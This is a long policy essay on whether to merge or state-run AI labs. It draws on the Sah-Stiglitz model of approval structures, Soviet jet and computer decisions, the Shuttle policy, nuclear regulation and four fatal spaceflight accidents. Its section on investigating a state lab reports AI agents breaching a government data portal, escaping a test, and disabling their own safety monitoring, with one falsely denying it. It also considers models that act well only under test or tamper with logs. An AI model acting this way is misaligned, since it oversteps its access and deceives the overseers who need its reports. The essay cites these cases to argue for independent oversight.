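People who choose among projects can back a bad one or reject a good one. The Soviet state made both errors in 1941, when it shelved Lyulka's turbojet and funded a rocket fighter. Rules that prevent one error usually cause more of the other, so the best way to organize decisions depends on which error does more harm.

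### One approval or several

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, built a simple model of this choice. Each reviewer judges whether a project is good or bad, sometimes wrongly, and tells colleagues only the verdict. In what they call a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve a project. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it, so a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another.

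Suppose two reviewers each independently approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If both must agree, they approve 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the good projects and 9% (0.3 × 0.3) of the bad ones. If either can approve a project alone, they approve 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) of the good projects and 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) of the bad ones.

The two systems reach different decisions only when the reviewers disagree. Sah and Stiglitz therefore recommend a polyarchy if the projects that divide reviewers are worth doing on average, and a hierarchy if they are not.

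In a hypothetical set of 100 research proposals, 10 are good. Each good one is worth $20 million, and each bad one wastes $1 million. If either of two reviewers can approve a proposal, the expected gain is about $146 million, compared with $120 million if both must agree. Requiring only one approval lets through dozens more failures, but the three additional successes are worth more than those failures waste.

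Suppose 100 AI models are awaiting release and 10 of them are dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings $1 billion in benefits, and releasing a dangerous one does $100 billion in damage. If either of two reviewers can approve a release, the expected loss is $424 billion. If both must agree, the expected loss is still $32 billion, so it would be better to release nothing. The expected gain is highest, at $29 billion, with four reviewers who each have a veto, but they would block 59% of the safe models.

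Research bets therefore suit a system where many people decide independently, while dangerous releases suit one where each person in a chain can say no. AI labs make both kinds of decision. Sah and Stiglitz note that an organization can mix the two systems, and that a market economy is loosely a polyarchy of hierarchies, with many rival firms that each have their own chain of approval. The table applies their formulas to labs that all consider the same project.

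| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Either of two reviewers | 96% | 51% |
| Two reviewers who must agree, as in one merged lab | 64% | 9% |
| Four labs, each with two reviewers who must agree | 98% | 31% |
| The same four labs, plus an outside regulator with a veto | 79% | 9% |

Four unregulated labs are much more likely than a merged lab to release something dangerous, because only one of them has to make a mistake. Adding a single regulator that judges no better than the labs cuts that risk to the merged lab's level and lets through more good models than the merged lab would. On these numbers, a government worried about dangerous releases would do better to license several labs than to merge them.

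That result depends on the four labs and the regulator making mistakes independently. If they all used the same safety tests, a model that fooled one would probably fool the rest. The regulator would also need as much information as the labs' own reviewers have, and the US government has no such body. Some damage can also happen before a lab applies to release a model, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test.

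Sah and Stiglitz concluded in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984) that the conditions favouring polyarchy were more plausible than those favouring hierarchy. They had ordinary business projects in mind, where the losses fall mainly on whoever approved them. They also thought the case for hierarchy might be stronger when one organization's decision affects the others, as the release of a dangerous model would.

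A hierarchy can match a polyarchy by delegating, but only if its leaders firmly commit not to interfere. Without that commitment, Sah and Stiglitz argued, people who have the right to intervene will also feel obliged to, and will spend effort collecting the information they need to do so. Soviet rulers could not make that commitment to their designers.

Sah and Stiglitz also looked at mistakes in choosing managers. In a polyarchy each manager picks their own successor, while in a hierarchy the senior manager picks both successors. A hierarchy is therefore more likely to end up with two competent managers, and also more likely to end up with two incompetent ones. A merged lab would take the same risk each time it got a new director.

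### Why bad projects continue

Someone who has approved a bad project can limit the damage by stopping it later. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist states seldom did this, so their firms largely ignored losses. He called this problem the soft budget constraint, and it kept doubtful Soviet jet projects going.

The usual explanations for why funders keep financing poor projects are political, such as a government's fear of unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that this can happen even when the funder cares only about money. In its model, a funder can't tell at the start which projects are good and need one payment, and which are poor and need two.

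Suppose a project needs two payments of $100 million each, and a poor project is worth $120 million once finished. After the first payment, the funder finds out that the project is poor. The first $100 million is already spent, so the funder gains $20 million by making the second payment, even though the project loses $80 million overall. People who propose poor projects can work this out in advance, so they apply.

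The outcome changes if the original funder has run out of money and must bring in another. The new funder will want a share of the proceeds and can't see how well the original funder supervised the work. Since the original funder will now keep only part of any gain, it supervises less, and the finished project is worth perhaps $90 million. Nobody will pay $100 million for that, so the project stops. If a cancelled project leaves its leader worse off than never starting, people with poor projects stop applying.

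Dewatripont and Maskin acknowledge that splitting the money in this way also has a drawback. Some excellent projects take a long time, and they lose their second payment too, so capable people choose quick projects with modest returns. A government that wanted long-term AI safety research might do better as a single funder than many investors would.

Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu extended the argument in 1998. If officials can't stop a project once it has started, they demand more evidence before approving it. The most original ideas have the least evidence behind them, so officials end up rejecting good projects too.

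*Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang, Xu and a co-author, 2020) cites Kornai's list of 87 revolutionary innovations since the birth of the Soviet Union, 86 of which came from capitalist economies. They argue that capitalist firms can commit to stopping bad projects by sharing the funding with outsiders, which a state that owns everything cannot do. In their data on drug companies, firms that formed more research alliances with small independent companies also invented more new drugs.

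Neither finding is conclusive. Kornai's list has only one Soviet entry, so it must leave out most of the country's firsts in space, and capitalist countries were richer to begin with. Successful drug companies may also find it easier to attract partners. The argument also does not depend on private ownership as such, since a large company that pays for all its own research has the same difficulty, and the frontier labs are becoming very large companies.

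Between 1932 and 1939 the Soviet state paid eleven establishments to develop steam turbines for aircraft, and the project failed. Harrison (2003), in *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, estimates that steam probably received more money than jets and rockets did, and perhaps as much as all other countries combined spent on it. Steam turbines looked like the safe choice because ships and power stations already used them. But even a working steam engine would have turned a propeller, so the aircraft could never have reached supersonic speeds.

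In August 1936 the deputy minister for heavy industry, Mikhail Kaganovich, called in the designers. He mocked one for having a turbine but no boiler, and complained that he had waited three years without results. He told another to get his engine into the air and promised, "Whatever it costs I'll pay." The projects continued for two or three more years, and four new ones began in 1937.

The Soviet state eventually stopped its steam projects, five in 1938 and the last two in 1939. Harrison found only one formal decision to close a project, and the rest disappeared from the plans. He calls the ending timely by Western standards, since two American projects and one in London were still running in about 1943. So a single state funder could end a bad technology sooner than scattered private ones did, once it decided to stop. But it could not tell which projects deserved to survive, and the same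 rounds of cuts also hit promising ones, including Korolev and Glushko's rocket glider.

American officials have similar trouble cancelling projects. The air force, for example, spent 13 years on its GPS control system. A state AI project would probably be harder to cancel, because the government would have spent far more money on it and anyone who proposed closing it would be accused of handing victory to China.

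### Only the Space Shuttle

In May 1978 President Carter decided that the reusable Space Shuttle would replace the several kinds of expendable rocket, which fly once, that the United States had been using for space launches. Aldridge describes what followed in *Assured Access*, but he is not a neutral witness because he led the campaign against the policy as under-secretary of the Air Force.

NASA had promised that the Shuttle would cost about a third as much as comparable rockets and be ready to fly again after seven days, and that a fleet of five would make about 55 flights a year. Some defence officials doubted this, but their superiors overruled them, believing Congress would pay for the Shuttle only if national security depended on it.

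By 1983 NASA had four Shuttles instead of five. Preparing one for its next flight took about 60 days and more than 6,000 people, nearly four times as many as planned. The fleet could make at most 24 flights a year, and each Shuttle carried nearly 20% less than NASA had promised. A NASA deputy administrator admitted in an internal memo that the agency had inflated its forecast of flights "far beyond any realistic limits" to make each one look cheaper.

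NASA had detected the mistake but had little reason to announce it, whereas the Air Force did because its satellites depended on the Shuttle. In January 1984 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to President Reagan that relying on the Shuttle alone had been a "serious mistake", and asked for a small number of expendable rockets as well. In its new launch strategy, the Pentagon called total reliance on the Shuttle "an unacceptable national security risk", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assuring Access to Space*.

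NASA took this as an insult to its engineers and pointed out that no Shuttle had ever failed. The White House budget office opposed the plan too. NASA asked Congress to insist on a much larger rocket, built from Shuttle parts, and then entered two designs of its own in the Air Force's competition. Aldridge says the Air Force's experts found one of these designs uncontrollable in flight, and that NASA officials warned companies that bidding could damage their relationship with the agency.

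Each year, the policy also became harder for the Air Force to reverse. The factories that made the old rockets were due to start closing at the end of 1984, and reopening them would have cost too much. Designers had meanwhile made satellites wider and heavier to suit the Shuttle, so the old rockets could no longer lift the biggest ones.

On 14 February 1985 the Air Force and NASA agreed that the Air Force would buy ten large Titan rockets and fly two a year from 1988. In return, it would use a third of all Shuttle flights for ten years. It had taken more than a year to win approval for this fairly cheap back-up to the Shuttle, and the new rocket would not be ready for more than three years.

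*Challenger* was lost eleven months later. An older Titan had failed in August 1985, and another exploded just after launch in April 1986. The country then had no way to launch its major satellites. *Recovery in Space*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the Shuttle did not fly again for more than two and a half years and that at least two dozen national security satellites sat in storage.

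The policy may also have made an accident more likely. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the system. The commission said that depending on one vehicle had created "a relentless pressure" to fly more often, and recommended that the country avoid such dependence, as NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* records. If rockets had been available to launch urgent satellites, NASA could have postponed a Shuttle flight more easily.

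Even if the Air Force had got its way immediately, the back-up plan would not have solved the problem in 1986, because Titan rockets were failing too. But the new Titan was already in development, so the Air Force could expand an existing programme instead of starting one.

The Air Force could win this argument because it had its own budget, its own friendly committee in Congress and private companies that still knew how to build rockets. Had it been a department inside NASA, Weinberger would probably never have heard its case. A government that merged the AI labs would need a similar critic, with enough money and standing to maintain a second option, and would have to decide on one before the old teams broke up.

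### Copying IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union took a similar gamble on computers. Its institutes had produced good machines, notably Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, which could do about a million operations a second. But their computers came in many incompatible families, so programs written for one would not run on another. Software was scarce, and every new model made the problem worse.

IBM had solved this in 1964 with its System/360, a range of large and small computers that all ran the same programs. At the end of 1969, the Soviet Union and its allies agreed to build a "Unified System" that would run IBM's software. Lebedev objected that this would condemn the country to following the Americans. Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural computers, wanted to work with the British company ICL, which was willing to share its designs. They lost, and the government moved many designers to the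 new series.

The first Soviet copies of IBM's computers went into production in the early 1970s, after IBM had already introduced a successor. Soviet engineers had to reconstruct much of the design without IBM's help. By 1986 the United States had about 1.3 million mainframes and minicomputers, and the Soviet Union had about 10,000. Soviet physicists were using machines comparable to American ones from twenty years earlier.

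Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on the decision. Boris Malinovsky, a Ukrainian computer engineer who wrote *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, thought it had ruined an original school of design. N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, American specialists on Soviet computing, studied the project in 1978 and were impressed that the Soviet bloc had absorbed such a complicated technology without its owner's cooperation. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, a chief designer of the series, defended the choice, arguing that it gave Soviet users a huge stock of ready-made programs.

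Malinovsky's view has an important weakness, because copying was not fatal in itself. Fujitsu and Hitachi also built computers that ran IBM's software, and both became strong international competitors. Soviet factories made poor chips and unreliable disk drives, which would have held back Lebedev's designs too. The Soviet Union also had no equivalent of the American firms that bought small computers in huge numbers.

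However, the Japanese companies competed with each other, and customers who disliked their machines could buy from someone else. The Soviet decision committed most of the industry's designers to one approach, leaving little chance that a rival would prove it wrong. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the state replaced several decision-makers with one chain of approval for an uncertain research decision, where rejecting a good idea was a serious mistake.

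Some variety survived the consolidation. Lebedev's institute went on designing its own machines for the military, including the Elbrus supercomputers for missile defence, and factories kept making the BESM-6 until 1987. Another ministry copied American minicomputers. Defenders of the consolidation can fairly say that original Soviet designs had a chance to overtake the copies and did not, but it was not a very good chance, because those designs had a small share of the resources and mostly served military customers.

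*Innovation in centralized organizations* (Chulkov, 2014) applies Sah and Stiglitz's model to the Soviet economy as a whole. Chulkov points to a sharp slowdown in innovation and growth after the reform of 1965, which gave central ministries back the control they had lost to regional councils under Khrushchev. Of the theories he compares, he thinks the hierarchy model fits the slowdown best. The timing is suggestive, but Soviet growth also slowed for several other reasons, including a shrinking supply of new workers.

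Merging AI labs would closely parallel the unification of computers. Although most frontier labs already build on the transformer, a merger would still reduce variety because the merged lab would also standardize its software, chips and training methods. Replacing all of that later would be expensive. If a better approach then appeared abroad, the lab could recognize its mistake quickly and still take years to correct it.

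### Promoter and regulator

Mistakes are harder to report to an organization that wants the project to succeed. The United States tried this arrangement with nuclear power. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission, which already made the country's nuclear weapons, to both encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from it.

The conflict soon became clear. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own safety advisers reported that there was not enough evidence to be sure the design was safe at that site. The commission kept the report from the public and granted a construction permit anyway. A trade union sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

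The AEC could correct itself when outsiders pushed. After the row over Fermi 1, Congress gave the safety advisers legal status and required their reports to be public. A similar fight began in the early 1970s, when small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some experts from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted its safety rules. The commission tightened the rules at the end of 1973, but by then few critics trusted it.

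In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the regulators still had some of the AEC's attitude of promoting nuclear power. A new AI regulator staffed from the labs, or from the agencies that buy their models, may likewise not be independent at once.

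The split also left out the government's own weapons plants. Companies had to satisfy the new commission to run a reactor, but the Department of Energy went on supervising its own factories. One was Rocky Flats, near Denver, where Rockwell made plutonium parts for bombs under contract. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

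The Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant shows both the danger of state ownership and a possible remedy. The federal agency that owned the plant supervised it badly for years, but other parts of the same government could investigate it because they had laws to enforce and a contractor to prosecute. No federal law yet defines a safe AI training run, so FBI agents investigating a state AI lab today would have no such standard to check it against.

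### Who would investigate a state lab

Many outsiders can demand answers from a private lab when something goes wrong. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). That is a lot for a company to disclose while preparing to sell shares. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, so we can't tell from the list how many incidents there were.

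In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Competition did not make OpenAI report the breach quickly, and may have given it a reason to wait.

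The Super Intelligence Force warned the labs about such delays in October, and its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, Stan reported. But the force had no new rules to enforce.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers as well as competition, has stronger powers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the probe could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

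The FTC is not well suited to regulating AI safety. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a lab that honestly described a reckless experiment might be in less trouble than one that exaggerated its precautions. The threat of subpoenas may also lead staff to write less down. But the FTC does not build AI itself, and it can compel a lab to hand over documents and answer questions.

The FTC's consumer protection powers apply to companies and people, not to federal agencies, so it couldn't use them against a lab run by the government. Private lawsuits would also be harder, because American law protects the government from many claims about its policy choices. Australia would be in a weaker position too. It can threaten to regulate an American company, but a breach by a US government lab would lead to a dispute with its most important ally, which both governments might prefer to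 keep quiet.

One clear advantage of a state lab is that Washington would not have to wait for a company to decide that an incident was worth reporting, and officials could stop the work the same day. That advantage is lost if the officials who hear about the incident are also responsible for the project's progress, as NASA's were when they learned how few flights the Shuttle could make.

If the state runs the labs, choosing who investigates an accident becomes a political decision made afterward. After the Apollo fire of January 1967, NASA's administrator, James Webb, told President Johnson that the agency was best qualified to investigate, and it did. After *Challenger*, the White House appointed an outside panel instead, a contrast NASA draws in its history of that inquiry. An internal board might have heard McDonald's account of the night before the launch, but it would have been less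 free to publish what he said.

Both inquiries began because everybody could see that something terrible had happened. Rockets usually fail in public. Even the secretive Soviet Union could not hide that the N-1 had destroyed its launch pad, because American satellites photographed the damage. Rocky Flats also left traces in the soil and water around it.

An AI model can fail without leaving any such sign. It might copy data, sabotage an experiment or learn to behave well only during tests, and the only evidence could be in records that the lab controls and the model might tamper with. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this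 might be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI published these cases itself, so outsiders could question whether "benign" was the right word. In a classified project, the same judgement might never be made public. An independent investigator of a state lab would therefore need its own copy of the logs as well as the power to hold an inquiry after an accident, because there may be no accident to prompt an inquiry. The logs would have to be collected as the models run and stored where neither the lab's managers nor its models could alter them.

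## Safety culture in four fatal accidents

Even a project with good logs and independent investigators depends on how its people behave when a problem threatens a deadline. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and rules that determine whether safety outweighs schedule when the two conflict. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in their 1986 report on the explosion that April at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine.

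The phrase "safety culture" spread before anyone had agreed what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes that make nuclear safety "an overriding priority". The group expected every plant operator to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added more than a hundred questions to check that claim. Examples include whether junior staff can take a worry straight to the plant manager, whether anyone's attitude to safety has ever decided a promotion, and whether managers use a restart delayed for safety reasons to show that safety comes first.

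The group also had to correct its account of Chernobyl. In 1986 it relied on what Soviet experts told it and put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 it gave more weight to a design flaw, which made the reactor's power jump briefly when operators inserted the control rods to shut it down. Engineers had seen this at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but nobody had fixed it. The group now blamed deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations" (quoted in *Much ado about safety culture*, 2006).

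Attitudes are hard to observe, but written records can show who had the power to stop work, whether bad news reached the people in charge, what managers did to the schedule when a problem appeared, and whether they published what went wrong. Four fatal accidents in Soviet and American state programmes left enough records to compare them on these points.

### The R-16 missile, October 1960

Mikhail Yangel's design bureau developed the R-16, an intercontinental missile that burned storable propellants like Glushko's, which ignite on contact with each other. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted it to fly before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. The original target had been July 1961, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*.

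RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs the last two days. Crews at the test range in Kazakhstan fuelled the first R-16 on 23 October and found a leak, which managers judged acceptable. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of the membranes that kept propellant out of the engines. After that, the missile could stay fuelled for only about two days. There was no procedure for draining it, and the corrosive propellant would have left it unusable for another launch attempt.

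Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the range, later said that his team had proposed draining the missile anyway and that his superiors refused. *The Nedelin Catastrophe* credits one officer, Lieutenant Colonel S. D. Titov, with recommending this at a meeting where nobody supported him. Technicians replaced valves and electrical parts while the missile was still fuelled.

The next evening, after another delay, Nedelin drove to the pad and sat on a chair within 20 metres of the rocket. The Kremlin had telephoned him at least twice that day to ask when the rocket would fly. About 250 people were nearby when someone reset a switch that controlled the order of events in flight. The rocket's batteries were already live, so the switch opened a valve and lit the second-stage engine, which burned through the full tank below it. The explosion killed Nedelin and, by official records, 91 others. Titov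 was among the injured. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with General Aleksandr Mrykin.

The range's safety rules required all nonessential people to leave before fuelling. Gerchik could not enforce them, because Nedelin was his boss. Nedelin also chaired the State Commission that ran the test and commanded the force waiting for the missile, so anyone who wanted to stop work had to persuade the person with the most to gain from a launch.

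Leonid Brezhnev led the investigators, who arrived the next morning. He told staff that the commission would punish nobody, because the guilty had been punished already. The IAEA later gave similar advice, since fear of punishment leads people to hide errors, but Brezhnev's decision also spared the officials in Moscow who had pressed for a launch. The commission privately criticized overconfident management and a badly designed control system. It called for more tests and better safety measures, and for repairing the pad within 10 to 15 days and resuming flights in November.

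Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to say the same. They refused at first to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors.

### Apollo 1, January 1967

On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo spacecraft on an unfuelled rocket in Florida. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. A fire broke out, the rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut, and all three men died. Investigators never identified the spark. They blamed a combination of conditions, which BTW Media lists as the sealed oxygen cabin, a great deal of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and plumbing, and poor provision for escape and rescue.

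NASA had not classified the test as hazardous, probably because there was no fuel in the rocket. The launch centre's safety office therefore had not taken the precautions it required for dangerous work. *Moonport*, a NASA history, reports that the office considered this the key finding of the inquiry. The people in Florida who could have insisted on precautions did not know they were needed, whereas at the R-16's pad everyone knew the danger and a marshal ignored it.

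Some people had come close to warning of the danger before the Apollo 1 fire. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, wrote to Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, about the risk of fire in the cabin. Shea replied that NASA thought it could prevent one from starting but that "if one ever does, we do have problems". Thomas Baron, a quality inspector at North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, compiled long complaints about the workmanship, and the company fired him in January 1967. NASA planned to launch in late February, and North American had delivered the spacecraft with more than a hundred engineering changes unfinished.

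NASA investigated itself, but its board reported in ten weeks and was blunt. NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) records that the board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous". The board said less about management, and Congress had to pursue that. Senator Walter Mondale asked about a harsh review of North American that the Apollo programme's director, Samuel Phillips, had written in 1965, and NASA's administrator, James Webb, seemed not to know of it. Baron also testified, and NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Report* web page links to his testimony beside the official findings.

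NASA redesigned the hatch to open outwards within seconds, removed much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch. It moved Shea to another job. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a permanent group of outside experts, to advise the agency.

### Soyuz 1, April 1967

Three months after the fire, the Soviet Union, which had not flown a crew for two years, launched Vladimir Komarov in the first crewed Soyuz. A second ship with three cosmonauts was to follow the next day and dock with his. Officials wanted a success for May Day, and according to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, the flight would also coincide with a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders.

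Soyuz was not ready, as all three uncrewed tests had failed in some way. One ship blew up before re-entry, another never left the ground, and the last came back with a hole in its base. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes a meeting on 14 April at which engineers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two new ships. The State Commission decided to start fuelling the rockets. General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary the next day that he was not confident of success but saw no "sufficiently weighty grounds" to object. He wanted proof of danger before he would object, although the tests had not shown that the ship was safe.

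At least three officials objected at different stages, but majority votes overruled them. One was Mrykin, the general who had shared a cigarette with Yangel in 1960. None of the three warned that the parachute might fail.

The left solar panel on Komarov's ship did not open, two of its steering systems failed, and controllers cancelled the second launch. He lined up the ship by hand and fired its engine to return. The main parachute then jammed in its container. The reserve tangled with a small parachute that should already have detached, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 km/h. The second ship had the same defect, so its three cosmonauts would almost certainly have died too.

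A well-known, much more dramatic story about the warnings comes from the book *Starman*, in which a former KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, claims that Yuri Gagarin, Komarov's backup, wrote a memo asking for a postponement and that officials buried it. Historians call the book's account grossly inaccurate, according to *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*. Gizmodo reports that the journalist Robert Krulwich, who had helped spread the story, later learned that the book's authors may never have met Russayev. The transcripts show Komarov calm until contact ended, contrary to another story that he screamed as he fell. His antennas for that stage of the flight were in the lines of the parachutes, neither of which opened properly.

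The official inquiry included Vasily Mishin, whose bureau had built the ship. It found that air pressure inside the capsule had squeezed the parachute container and trapped the parachute. Engineers privately shared a more embarrassing explanation, that factory workers had baked the capsule's heat-resistant coating without fitting the containers' lids, which left the inside walls rough and sticky. The Space Review could not determine which explanation was right, and some of the factory's workers angrily rejected the second. The inquiry recommended a larger, conical container with polished walls, which would have helped in either case.

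Its other effects were less reassuring. The government dismissed the chief parachute designer in 1968, after two more failures in tests, although the factory may have been at fault. The state news agency waited 12 hours to announce Komarov's death, said the flight had gone to plan until the landing, and blamed twisted parachute cords. Most of the details stayed secret for decades, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *First Fatal Spaceflight*.

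### Columbia, 2003

The space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and punched a hole in the front edge of the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the hole and *Columbia* broke up over Texas, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA's original rules had not allowed the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on at least 65 earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan had described the same pattern, the normalization of deviance, in NASA's decisions leading up to the *Challenger* accident. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster. Managers decided to keep flying before engineers had finished studying the incident.

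The day after *Columbia*'s launch, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the wing, and they tried three times to get the Defense Department to photograph it in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the requests after finding no official requirement for them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling this wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but he did not send it. A software model had predicted serious damage. The contractor's analysts discounted its result, partly because the model usually overestimated damage, although the foam was hundreds of times bigger than the debris in the tests on which the model was based.

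Ham had called the reasons for flying after the October strike "lousy". She was also due to help manage the next launch, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and it gave managers a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that date.

Within hours of the accident, NASA set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, under a plan it had written after *Challenger*. Members of Congress doubted the board's independence, so the agency changed its charter and added more outsiders. In *Lessons from Columbia* (Hofacker, 2023), one member says that an investigator he had brought in from the aviation regulator did most of the interview with Ham. The board held public hearings and published its report that August.

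The board concluded that NASA's organizational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". Managers had made engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as they had on the night before the *Challenger* launch. Sally Ride, the only person to serve on both inquiries, said during the second that she was hearing an echo. After 1986 NASA had created a safety office at its headquarters, as the Rogers Commission recommended, but by 2003 the office could not do its job. The shuttle programme still paid for most of the safety staff who checked it, budget cuts had reduced their numbers, and those in Ham's meetings hardly spoke.

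The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body that can refuse to waive a safety requirement and is not responsible for the schedule. It cited the US Navy's submarine programmes as models. NASA created such an authority, removed the foam that had caused the accident and began inspecting each shuttle in orbit.

In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against the second launch after the *Columbia* accident, because they still did not trust the foam on other parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, openly overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. Griffin's decision was debatable, but he knew what his experts thought when he made it, unlike the officials who launched *Challenger*.

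### Secrecy, outsiders and the power to stop

| Accident | Deaths | Date managers wanted to meet | Who investigated | When the public learned the cause | Next flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-16 | 92 in official records | 7 November 1960 | Party, defence and industry officials | 1989 | February 1961 |
| Apollo 1 | 3 | Moon landing by the end of 1969 | Mainly NASA staff, then Congress | April 1967 | October 1968, with a crew |
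| Soyuz 1 | 1 | May Day 1967 | A government commission that included the builder | Partly at once, the rest decades later | October 1968, with a crew |
| *Columbia* | 7 | 19 February 2004 | Mainly outsiders | August 2003 | July 2005 |

All four programmes belonged to a state, so state direction cannot explain why their inquiries were so different. State direction did not protect any of them from deadlines either. The first three were racing the other superpower. NASA in 2003 had no rival, and Russia was its partner on the space station, but it was under pressure from politicians who had lost patience with its budget overruns. A merged AI lab with no competitor would still have to keep its promises to a president and to Congress.

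Secrecy explains some of the difference, but the two secretive programmes also belonged to a one-party state with no free press or independent legislature. Secrecy also didn't prevent all learning. Soviet engineers fixed the parachute container, and although a faulty valve killed three more cosmonauts in 1971, Soyuz has not lost anyone since. NASA published the cause of the *Challenger* disaster in detail and still lost another shuttle 17 years later. A secretive organization can repair parts it can test, but it has more trouble answering a question like why three objectors lost a vote, because that means criticizing the people who control the inquiry.

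Secrecy also keeps others from learning from an accident. In March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union kept his death secret until 1986. *The Partnership*, a NASA history, records that after Komarov's death Webb, who did not know about Bondarenko, asked whether closer cooperation could have saved the lives both countries had lost. The news probably would not have saved the Apollo crew, because an oxygen fire had killed two US Navy divers in 1965 and NASA still misjudged the danger. But if an AI lab discovered a new way for models to escape their tests and kept it secret, other labs might have no other warning.

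Inquiries led by outsiders were better at examining managers. NASA's own board examined the Apollo spacecraft well, but a senator had to bring up the Phillips review. The *Columbia* board made NASA itself one of its main subjects. The Rogers Commission also consisted mainly of outsiders, but NASA let the reforms that followed it decay once attention moved on.

A separate safety authority is meant to outlast an inquiry, but it can do so only if it has its own budget and its consent is required. None of the four programmes had a body with both. Even that may not be enough, since NASA still had its technical authority when poor leadership and culture contributed to Starliner's troubles in 2024.

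### What outsiders can see of the AI labs

The latest broad outside assessment of AI companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for preparing for the most extreme risks.

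The index is clearest about who can stop work. OpenAI's leaders may override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement, and they found no defined decision-maker at xAI. Anthropic plans outside reviews of its risk reports and has a named officer responsible for its safety framework, but that officer works for the company. On paper, none of these arrangements is as strong as the one the *Columbia* board wanted.

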